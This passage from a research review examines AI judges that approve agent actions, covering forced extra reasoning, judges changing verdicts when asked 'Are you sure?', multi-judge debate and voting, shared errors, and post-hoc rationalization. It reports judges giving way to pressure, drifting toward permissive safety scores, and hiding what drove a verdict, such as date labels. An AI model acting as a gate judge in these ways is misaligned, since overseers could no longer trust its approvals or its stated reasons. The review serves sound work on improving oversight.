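None of these experiments made a judge keep reasoning after it was ready to give its verdict. The limits of 8,192 and 12,000 tokens were maximums, and even in Kim and colleagues' step-by-step procedure, the model decided when to stop reasoning about each step.

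Gains from higher effort settings could overstate the benefit of a mandated minimum. At a higher setting, a model may write thousands of extra tokens on a proposal it has trouble judging and very few on other proposals. A minimum adds tokens only to verdicts the model would otherwise reach quickly, where further reasoning may uncover the least.

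## What happens when a judge must continue after it has reached a verdict?

Researchers can make a judge continue past the point where it would have stopped by keeping its reasoning from ending, or by asking it to reconsider after it gives a verdict. Both methods are closer to a mandated minimum than a higher effort setting is, because the judge no longer decides when it has done enough.

### Adding "Wait"

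Budget forcing, the method behind the token minimum described earlier, adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to end its reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the word itself. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, a model counting the letter r in "raspberry" was about to stop with an answer of two. After "Wait", it reread the question, checked the letters again and found three.

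The average gains were smaller than this example might suggest. Budget forcing raised the model's score from 50% to 57% on a mathematics competition (two more problems out of 30), from 56.6% to 59.6% on difficult science questions, and from 92.6% to 93.0% on an easier mathematics test. The competition score had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the ending too often could make the model loop repetitively.

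Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, tried the method on a much smaller model that they had trained on long reasoning examples. It answered grade-school mathematics questions in 1 to 16 forced steps of up to 256 tokens each. More steps made it more accurate, but it also tended to backtrack and overthink, and it sometimes kept correcting itself after the software had prompted it for a final answer. Earlier studies they cite found that models with larger token budgets often went back and forth even on simple questions and abandoned correct answers. With one step, 75% of the small model's responses hit the token limit before they were complete, and with 16 steps 85% did. This was partly because the steps were short, while the training examples ran to as many as 10,000 tokens.

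Further training that rewarded short, correct answers worked better than forcing alone. It raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points and cut token use by 41.8%. A model that reasons badly at length may therefore benefit more from better training than from a longer minimum.

### Making a judge check again

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models as verifiers rather than problem solvers. A verifier reads a worked solution to a mathematics problem and decides whether it is correct. Some verifiers had trouble stopping even before anyone forced them to continue. One got stuck on a simple function and kept repeating the same objection to the problem's wording. Others kept trying different ways to check a solution until they ran out of tokens, or solved the problem themselves and never said whether the given solution was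 right.

A verifier with 14 billion parameters produced outputs that were unusable for reasons like these 13% of the time on one set of problems and 19% of the time on another. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters did so more than half the time. The larger verifier's correct verifications were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens. Its wrong ones varied more in length, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens.

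That pattern doesn't show that length causes errors, because hard solutions probably take longer to check, just as the medical residents spent longer on the cases they got wrong. But a loop is a failure however hard the problem is, because the verifier never finishes. These are early reasoning models, and newer ones may loop less often.

Khalifa and colleagues made verifiers keep reasoning after they had reached a verdict on 200 problems. The verifiers reasoned for up to four rounds, and each new round began with a phrase such as "Let me double check" or "Did I miss something?" The researchers varied the phrase because repeating it made the model repeat its previous round. The ordinary verifier's score fell once it had used more than about 16,000 tokens. A verifier trained on 1,000 examples of good checking made better use of the extra rounds.

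This is the closest experiment to a token minimum for an AI judge. It suggests that the effect of forced checking depends on how well the model has learned to check, and that forced checking can lower performance. However, the score combines performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so the lower score could come from more false approvals, more false rejections or more unfinished verdicts.

An operator who sets a minimum must also decide what the gate does when the judge loops and never finishes. If the gate blocks the action, these loops add false rejections. If it uses the judge's first verdict, the minimum doesn't improve the decision in that case.

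### Several verifications or one long one

The same computation could instead produce several fresh readings. Aida, Yano and colleagues tested both options in *推論時スケーリングにおける検証戦略の比較分析* ("a comparative analysis of verification strategies in test-time scaling"), presented in March 2026 at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing.

Three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, served as judges and scored answers from 1 to 5. The answers came from nine kinds of task, including reasoning, safety and tool use, and each judge was also given a reference answer and a rubric. In the parallel version, the judge assessed each answer up to 16 times from scratch, and the most common score became the final one. In the sequential version, the judge assessed the answer once, and the software then replaced its score with "wait" and let it continue, for up to 16 assessments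 in all. Aida and colleagues also tried mixtures of the two. They measured how closely each version's scores followed those of human raters.

In most settings, the parallel version agreed with the human raters more closely than the sequential version did. Aida and colleagues show this advantage only in graphs, so its size is hard to state. They suggest that a continued assessment keeps and reinforces any wrong premise from its first attempt, while separate assessments bring in different considerations and can outvote individual mistakes.

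To test this idea, they compressed the judge's reasoning with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repeated passages compress well, so the compressed length is a rough measure of how much distinct material the judge wrote. It predicted agreement with the human raters better than the number of tokens did:

| Judge | Variation explained by number of tokens | Variation explained by compressed length |
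|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 81% |

These figures fit the idea that repetitive checking adds little, but they don't prove it. Separate assessments probably produce more varied text, and voting also cancels random errors, so compressed length may partly reflect the judge having several votes. The result is still a good reason not to measure deliberation by counting tokens.

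Other comparisons are less clear. When Khalifa and colleagues gave both approaches the same token budget, the results were about equal, though separate verifications did slightly better in some cases. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that one long attempt works better than voting, but they tested voting on a model without the special training given to the model that reasoned at length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

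Another advantage of fresh readings is that they can run in parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that voting could reach the same accuracy on mathematics problems 1.6 times as fast as budget forcing, although budget forcing used tokens more efficiently. Speed matters at a gate because the agent has to wait for the verdict.

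### When someone asks the judge whether it is sure

A judge may also have to defend a verdict it has already given. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, studied this in nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models performed 14 judging tasks drawn from six datasets. Three datasets concerned whether an AI's response was safe, and the others covered toxic language, the detection of AI-written text, and hedging or refusal in answers to political questions. Each kind of judgment had a yes-or-no version and a five-point-scale version.

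The experimenters first recorded a baseline verdict without pressure. They then either repeated the question in separate conversations or continued the same conversation with a challenge. The mildest challenge was "Are you sure about that assessment? Please reconsider carefully." In other challenges, they argued for the opposite verdict, attributed that argument to an expert, or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge. Each challenge lasted ten turns.

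The table shows how many verdicts differed from the baseline. A score on the five-point scale counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points, which partly explains why scores look steadier than yes-or-no verdicts.

| Challenge | Yes or no, first turn | Yes or no, tenth turn | Scale, first turn | Scale, tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
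| Claimed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All four in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |

Another model that tailored its arguments to the judge's replies generally changed more verdicts by the end than these fixed scripts did.

Mild doubt is the most relevant challenge for a minimum deliberation step because it prompts reconsideration without offering evidence or argument. It immediately changed one in seven yes-or-no verdicts. Repeating the identical question in a new conversation changed only about 5.5% of them on average, so most of the effect came from the doubt rather than ordinary variation.

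However, these percentages overstate how often verdicts would change in everyday use, because the experimenters deliberately chose borderline cases for most of the datasets. On one safety dataset, they repeated the yes-or-no experiment with 100 ordinary cases, and the share of verdicts that changed fell from 28.0% to 19.6% under mild doubt and from 29.0% to 16.3% under claimed consensus. The rates might be lower still for an approval gate that handles mostly routine commands.

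The experimenters also left reasoning off for the OpenAI and Claude models. It was on for both Gemini models and one of the two versions of Grok 4.1. Those three models kept their verdicts most often, about 79–81% of the time across all the challenges, while the other six ranged from 42% to 70%. The best comparison is between the two versions of Grok, which kept 81% of their verdicts with reasoning and 65% without. The results may therefore overstate how often a judge that reasons would change its verdict when challenged. But the reasoning version of Grok was also the least consistent of the nine models when asked the identical question again, changing its verdict 11.7% of the time.

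### Most changes were for the worse

Five of the six datasets have known answers, so the experimenters could tell whether a change corrected a wrong verdict or replaced a correct one with a wrong one. Under the scripted challenges, 56–63% of the changes made a correct verdict wrong. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the judges gave in more than they accurately reassessed.

The percentage alone can't support that conclusion. If most baseline verdicts were right, most changes could turn right verdicts into wrong ones even if wrong verdicts were more likely to change. *Jagged Judges* doesn't report the baseline verdicts' accuracy, which we would need to calculate how often right and wrong verdicts each change. But we can calculate both rates for different assumed accuracies.

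On the five datasets with known answers, about 28% of yes-or-no verdicts changed under repeated mild doubt. If 60% of those changes turned a right verdict wrong, which is near the middle of the reported range, then out of 1,000 verdicts, 168 would become wrong and 112 would become right.

| Assumed baseline accuracy | Right verdicts that change | Wrong verdicts that change | Accuracy afterwards |
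|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 28% | 54.4% |
| 70% | 24% | 37% | 64.4% |
| 80% | 21% | 56% | 74.4% |

Accuracy falls by 5.6 percentage points in every row, so the practical warning holds, but the explanation depends on the baseline accuracy. At 60%, the judge abandons right and wrong verdicts equally readily, and below that it would abandon right ones more readily. At 80%, wrong verdicts are more than twice as likely to change as right ones, so the judge has some ability to identify its mistakes, but there are too few of them for the corrections to offset the right verdicts it abandons. On these figures, the baseline could not have been above about 89%, because there would have been fewer wrong verdicts than the 112 the judge corrected.

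By the earlier arithmetic, a second fresh reading changes as many verdicts from right to wrong as from wrong to right on average, so half of the changes on yes-or-no questions would be from right to wrong. In *Jagged Judges*, the share was 56–63%, so on average these judges would have done better to start again than to answer the challenge.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports data that closely match this prediction. AI judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They saw the question presented in different ways, but nobody challenged their answers. On one dataset, 701 right verdicts became wrong and about 699 wrong ones became right. On another, the figures were 549 and about 525. Across three datasets, wrong verdicts were 1.6 to 5.4 times as common among the verdicts that changed as among all verdicts. Wrong verdicts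 were easier to change, but the changes brought almost no net gain because right verdicts were much more numerous.

The effect of a challenge also depends on which verdict it favours. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added misleading cues to judging prompts and found that the odds of a change were 1.54 times as high for right verdicts as for wrong ones, largely because most of the cues favoured the worse response or counted against the better one. Three of the four challenges in *Jagged Judges* have a similar problem. They always argue against the judge's baseline verdict, so a judge that starts out right is given arguments only for the wrong verdict. The fourth, mild doubt, gives no argument, but because there are only two possible verdicts, doubting one still suggests the other.

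### Towards blocking or towards permitting

Asking a judge to reconsider may not make it more cautious. In *Jagged Judges*, changes to yes-or-no verdicts leaned towards the stricter verdict under every kind of challenge, but changes on the five-point scale leaned towards the more permissive one. The experimenters suggest that a judge can move a score towards permission gradually, while it has to change a yes-or-no verdict all at once.

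Much of the lean towards strictness comes from the political questions, where the "strict" verdict meant that a response hedged or refused. The lean is weaker on the safety datasets, which matter most for a gate. On the three safety datasets, 45%, 55% and 48% of the changes to yes-or-no verdicts under mild doubt went towards "unsafe", so there was no clear lean. When the judge used a scale, only 25%, 38% and 13% of the changes went that way. Asking a safety judge whether it is sure therefore doesn't reliably make it more careful, and may well make it more lenient if it gives scores.

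The wording of the question can also matter. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that pressure moved models' answers to yes-or-no questions towards "no". Some questions were asked in two opposite forms, so that "no" meant wrong in one and acceptable in the other. If gate judges behave the same way, pressure would produce more blocks when the question is "May this action proceed?" and more approvals when it is "Should this action be blocked?"

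### Predicting which verdicts will change

*Jagged Judges* also looked for a simple way to predict which verdicts would be unstable. The best predictor was agreement among models, measured as the number of the nine judges on the majority side before any challenge. The larger the majority, the less often the verdicts changed later, with an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude. The correlation was 0.42 for how consistently a judge answered the identical question, and 0.37 for whether its verdict stayed the same when the order of two opposing arguments was swapped. Agreement among models predicted stability in all 84 combinations of task and challenge.

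This probably works because some cases are harder to classify. On one safety dataset, judges faced with a claimed consensus changed 26.6% of their yes-or-no verdicts on cases where the human annotators had been unanimous, and 37.0% on cases where the annotators had been split. An operator could similarly use disagreement between two or three models to find approvals that deserve another look.

Agreement between models is a better guide to stability than to correctness, because the models may all share an error. Even a model that is certain of its answer may change it when challenged. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's answer to a moral question 21 times and then challenged it. The effect of a mildly worded opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on average when the samples were mixed. But even when all 21 samples agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 17.5 percentage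 points more often after this challenge than when it was simply asked again.

Different judges may also change their verdicts on different cases. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded prompts without changing their meaning and recorded which clear cases got a different verdict. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdict in fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. If three judges each changed 5% of their verdicts independently, a majority vote would change at most 0.75% of the time. This favours having different models each judge the case afresh over questioning one model repeatedly.

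### Starting again or building on the first verdict

Fresh readings are useful only if the judge sometimes reaches a different verdict, and models differ greatly in how often they do. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one small OpenAI model never changed its verdict on some questions and changed it 46% of the time on another. A compulsory second reading by Haiku 4.5 would almost always produce the same verdict as the first, so it would use more compute with very little benefit.

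Reconsideration has a different weakness, because a judge that can see its earlier answer tends to keep it, even when nobody defends it. Huang and Zhang measured this in about 760,000 trials with 11 recent models, most of them running without visible reasoning. In each trial, the model saw a question, an earlier answer and a request to answer again. The control version was a neutral second look, identical except that it left out the challenge to the earlier answer.

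In some trials, the model saw an earlier answer that it gave only occasionally, so a fresh reading would usually have reversed it. The model reversed the answer 53% as often as a fresh reading would have when it saw only the answer, and 37–40% as often when it also saw written reasons. If this carries over to approval gates, a judge that approves a bad deletion on an unlucky reading is less than half as likely to correct the mistake by rereading its own justification as by starting again. The questions were about everyday morality, so the exact figures probably won't transfer.

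Challenging a judge makes it more likely to change its answer, but how much more depends heavily on the model. Compared with the neutral request, a hedged objection changed another 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers, 15.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 21.7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The figures from *Jagged Judges* apply to rules that ask the judge whether it is sure. They probably overstate how many verdicts would change under a rule that tells the judge to check each branch again before confirming its verdict.

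Forced continuation has features of both. The judge's earlier reasoning stays in view, so a wrong premise can persist, as Aida and colleagues suggest. Nobody has objected to the verdict, but the word "Wait" is not neutral. In Muennighoff and colleagues' training examples, it often came just before a correction, so the model has learned that a correction tends to follow. That could help explain both the recount of "raspberry" and why some models abandon right answers.

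A changed verdict doesn't show that the judge checked anything. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions, one model reworked the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work. Including a worked calculation in the earlier answer didn't solve the problem, because it could make a model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

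## Does discussion among several AI judges help?

In a typical discussion, each judge first gives a verdict alone, with reasons. The software then shows every judge the others' reasons and asks for a new verdict. After a set number of rounds, the final verdicts go to a vote. Morandi notes that earlier debate methods all fix the number of rounds in advance, so they already contain a kind of minimum deliberation requirement.

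In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), each model first solves the problem by itself. In two further rounds, it receives its own previous answer and the other models' answers, with an instruction to change its answer only for "a concrete logical reason".

### Pooling votes and talking

A panel of five could outperform a single judge because it has five votes or because its members hear one another's arguments. An experimenter has to compare the final vote with a simple majority of the votes cast before discussion to find out what discussion adds.

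*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison with panels of five copies of a small open model. The panels answered seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| Model | One copy alone | Majority of first answers | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
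|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Pooling the first answers raised accuracy by about 5 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. Two rounds of discussion then lowered it by about 3 points for both, and longer discussions lowered it further.

Qwen's loss over the first two rounds came from arithmetic. One copy got 81% of the arithmetic questions right and a majority vote of five first answers got 99%, but the vote after two rounds got 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged about 73% both before the discussion and after two rounds, then lost about two points by the fifth round.

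The arithmetic result also suggests how discussion can do harm. After reading one another's answers, several copies may adopt the same mistake, and the vote can then no longer remove it.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical model of why discussion adds so little. Suppose a judge's belief is like an urn with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so the judge answers correctly 60% of the time. The judge reads five answers from judges with the same belief and adds a matching ball for each. On average, 3 of the 5 are right, which leaves 9 right balls out of 15, still 60%. A single discussion can raise the belief to 73%, if all five answers are right, or lower it to 47%, if only one is. The average over many discussions stays at 60%, a property that makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

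The model assumes that judges respond only to how many others gave each answer. If they could tell good reasons from bad ones, their beliefs would drift towards the truth. But the individual copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that these small models couldn't make that distinction reliably.

### Panels that judge

Most of those questions did not involve judging. The exception was a set of paired chatbot replies, where the model predicts which reply people preferred. Scores on that set stayed close to 50% with or without discussion.

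Laddha and colleagues tested discussion among small AI judges that marked answers as correct or incorrect. Three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration. Voting without discussion helped very little, adding 0.06 percentage points once accuracy was near 89%.

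Feng and colleagues tested how often AI judges contradict themselves when comparing pairs of answers. A panel of three strong models that voted without discussion did so on 24.5% of difficult pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. The researchers also tested ChatEval, in which copies of one model discuss the answers in roles such as critic and scientist. With a small Qwen3 model, contradictions on difficult pairs rose from 38.6% to 65.1%. With a larger one, they fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on difficult pairs but rose from 18.0% to 26.1% on easy pairs. The panels combined different models while the discussions used copies of one, so discussion may not explain all of the difference in results.

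Earlier results for ChatEval were better. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that ChatEval improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10–16% over a single judge. But that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having several opinions from the benefit of discussing them.

### When the majority starts out right or wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested discussion in more detail. Judges had to pick the true statement from a pair about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. They gave a first answer, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and answered again. Some of them then discussed the case with other judges. The "debate" in the title is the one the judges read, not this later discussion.

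The experimenters put a true or false general belief in each AI judge's instructions. This let them build panels of three with a 2–1 majority, and panels of seven with a 4–3 majority, on either the right or the wrong side. Because half of the panels leaned the wrong way by design, accuracy near 50% doesn't show how such judges normally perform, and the important result is the change in accuracy.

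The discussion had three rounds, in which judges stated their main points, replied to one another and gave final verdicts. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, final accuracy was 53.8% under a simple vote without discussion and 50.0% after a discussion that could end in disagreement, a difference that could be due to chance. When the judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy was 44.0%, significantly lower than with either of the other two methods.

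Enforced consensus hurt panels that began with a correct majority, lowering their accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion. Panels that began with a wrong majority barely improved. If they made up half of all panels, the overall figures imply that their accuracy rose only from about 5% to 6%.

Judges in the minority often gave way. Without a consensus requirement, 25% of them changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. With the requirement, the figures were 54% and 5%. This would be useful if wrong minorities gave way more often than right ones, but in panels of identical models the opposite happened:

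| Panel, no consensus required | Right minority judges who gave up the right answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

This is especially dangerous at a gate that requires unanimous approval. Suppose one of three identical judges correctly objects to deleting the branches. The objection blocks the deletion if the gate counts first votes, but if it counts votes after a discussion, the objector might drop the objection, as about a quarter of the judges in a correct minority did here, and the gate would then approve. An operator could prevent this by making any first-round block final.

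In mixed panels of seven judges, average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while in panels of seven identical judges it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. With three judges, the difference between mixed and identical panels could be due to chance. The judges in mixed panels differed in both their models and the personal backgrounds that the experimenters assigned, so either difference could explain the gain. Carro and colleagues also did not test a majority vote in mixed panels. The 64.3% is an average over individual judges, and a majority vote taken before the discussion might have been as accurate.

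Expanding panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any procedure.

The human results follow a similar pattern when reading and discussion are separated. Reading opposing arguments improved people's accuracy, but discussing the case with other judges produced no measurable gain. People judging alone improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading the debate. Other participants read it and then talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it. The highest human accuracy, 65.3%, came from a vote that gave more weight to confident participants.

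AI judges without planted beliefs gained less from reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and three other commercial models did not change significantly. The AI judges started with much higher accuracy than the people did, so they had less to learn. Newer models may respond differently.

### Judges that refuse to move

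Discussion can also make little difference because judges rarely change their positions. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) restaged the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve copies of a model played the jurors, and in most runs eleven began with an assigned vote of guilty. The jury voted after every twelve turns, and the run ended when all the jurors agreed or when three votes in a row brought no change.

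Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without agreement. GPT-4o juries averaged about one changed vote per run, even with an instruction to keep an open mind. Juries of Llama 4 Scout, an open model, averaged two changed votes without the instruction and six with it. The one acquittal came from a Llama jury whose members had no assigned first vote.

A single holdout can hang a jury, so the 17 failures make the models look more rigid than they were, and the counts of changed votes are more informative. The experiment is also small and artificial, with three runs per condition and a script that makes characters stubborn. Ersoz attributes the difference between the models to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish that. The result does show that a long exchange of arguments can leave nearly every vote unchanged.

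### Different models, same mistakes

A panel can outvote a mistake only if most of its members don't make it. Using different models should help, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

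A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation here was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. At the same correlation, three judges are worth 1.7, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap among ten open models, which were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

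In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at how often judges give the same wrong verdict. They compared ordinary AI judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. All applied the same written criteria to material that people had already rated, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues.

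They then took 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The other three judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. More reasoning did not help, as the share was 97.2% at high effort. With a second model of Jev's type, the share was 86.5%, compared with 48% expected.

Some of these may not be real mistakes. Human raters disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors that had several ratings, and they may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. But the judges also repeated Jev's other errors more often than expected by chance.

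The judges' errors overlapped, so a jury had little to gain. On rating scales with several levels, the three ordinary judges and Jev were all wrong on 17–32% of verdicts in six of the seven datasets, and on 64% in the seventh. A jury that took the middle verdict of the three ordinary judges never significantly beat the most accurate single judge, and on the essays it trailed that judge by 12.8 points.

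Discussion, like voting, helps less when judges make the same errors. If every judge misreads "old branches" in the same way, none will raise the objection that would correct the others, and each will read more arguments for the same mistake.

### When one judge knows something the others don't

The case for discussion is much stronger when the judges have different evidence. Suppose three judges review the branch deletion, but only one has seen in the repository's history that a colleague committed work that morning. A majority vote would approve the deletion by two to one. In a discussion, the third judge could report the commit, giving the other two a good reason to change their verdicts.

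This fits the wider evidence on debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They cite an earlier experiment in which AI judges benefited from debate when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

Theory also suggests that discussion can help under the right conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' neutral result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a majority vote. In the proof, one response that strongly fits the truth makes right answers more likely in the next round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs drift towards the truth if judges give more weight to confident answers and confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same drift from training models to criticise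 arguments accurately. All three arguments depend on a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and confidence is a risky signal when judges share their most confident errors.

An operator can often get the same benefit without discussion by showing all three judges the repository history. Discussion is more useful when the evidence is too long for one judge to read well, or when access rules prevent the judges from seeing the same files. None of the panel experiments described here divided the evidence this way, so we don't know how much discussion would help in these cases.

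### More rounds after the judges agree

Discussion tends to help most in the early rounds. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, tested it on a different task, correcting false assumptions in users' questions. One model role proposed a correction, another criticised it, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. Results levelled off after two or three rounds, and the best ones usually came within the first two. Wang and colleagues warn that further rounds can add noise. The round limits were maximums, because the discussion stopped as soon as the first two roles agreed.

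*Meta-Moderator* (2026) compared debates of fixed and flexible length. In both versions, a trained moderator chose the final answer. The fixed debates always ran for three rounds, while the moderator decided when to stop the flexible ones. With a small Llama model, the flexible version scored 2 to 10 percentage points higher on all five tests.

Extra judges and rounds can also use many more tokens. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), one model alone got 83.4% on questions about legal contracts. Debates among three, five or seven models got 80–81% and used between 2.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. On a general-knowledge test, seven models got 92.6% and one model got 90.8%, but the seven used nearly six times as many tokens.

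If three judges all approve the branch deletion in their first verdicts and a rule requires two more rounds, the gate makes six more calls. In each call, a judge reads reasons for a conclusion it has already reached. In the urn model, a judge that starts with 6 balls for approval and 4 against, and reads two approvals in each round, ends with 10 and 4. Its belief in approval rises from 60% to 71%, whether or not the deletion is safe. A judge may still notice a problem on rereading, but so could one judge reconsidering alone.

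An operator who wants real disagreement from a unanimous panel would have to assign one judge to argue for blocking. *When AIs Judge AIs* describes one such system, DEBATE, which adds a critic and outperformed earlier single-judge methods at rating summaries and dialogue. But at a gate, a critic that must always object would also object to harmless deletions.

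## Does the extra reasoning decide the verdict or only justify it?

An AI judge that must reason before it approves an action may use the reasoning to reach its verdict, or it may rationalize by settling on a verdict early and then writing reasons to fit it. If it rationalizes, requiring more reasoning would leave the verdict unchanged and make a wrong approval look better supported.

### How to test for rationalization

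An honest reason and an excuse can look the same, so experimenters change something that shouldn't matter, keep the evidence the same and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, and the written reasons never mention the change, they have left out something that influenced the verdict. For the branch deletion, an operator could show the judge the same command and repository twice, padding the agent's message with repetition the second time.

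Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this kind of test on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model chose between two answers to a factual question or two pieces of creative writing. The experimenters labelled one text as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points. The date never appeared in either model's reasons.

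Two other models did refer to the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points.

These judges had to state their choice before giving a reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. The experiment shows that an explanation written after a verdict can be a poor guide to what caused the verdict, but a minimum deliberation step would require the reasoning before the verdict.

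### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside models for their answers before the models had written any reasoning. They tested five small models (roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters) from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a social action is acceptable and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

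Cox and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, just before it began reasoning about each question. They averaged these lists over the training questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is a direction in the model's activity that points from "no" to "yes". They used this direction to predict the model's final answers to 500 new questions.

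The first column of figures below shows how well this worked, measured as the chance that a random "yes" case scored higher than a random "no" case. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The other columns show how often the final answer changed when the experimenters deleted the reasoning or replaced it with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. Those tests used 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task.

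| Question | Prediction score | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this social action acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

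The questions about social actions most resemble what a judge does at a gate. The model's answers to them could be predicted almost perfectly before it reasoned, and deleting the reasoning hardly ever changed them. But wrong reasoning sometimes did, so the model leaned strongly toward an answer early on but could still change it.

An early answer does no harm if it is right. To see what happens when it is wrong, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its internal activity towards the other answer while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. One model, asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer.

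Cox and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 reversed answers. Only 47 had a false premise that supported the new answer, as in the Messi example. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and 108 had both faults. In many of those 108, the push may have left the model unable to reason properly. The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. The experiment shows that a model can invent reasons for an answer it has been pushed towards, but not how often models do this on their own.

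The results also differed for GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and pushing its activity had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer while they reason. That is encouraging for approval gates, since many current judges are reasoning models, but the evidence comes from only one model.

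### Padding, labels and three ways of judging

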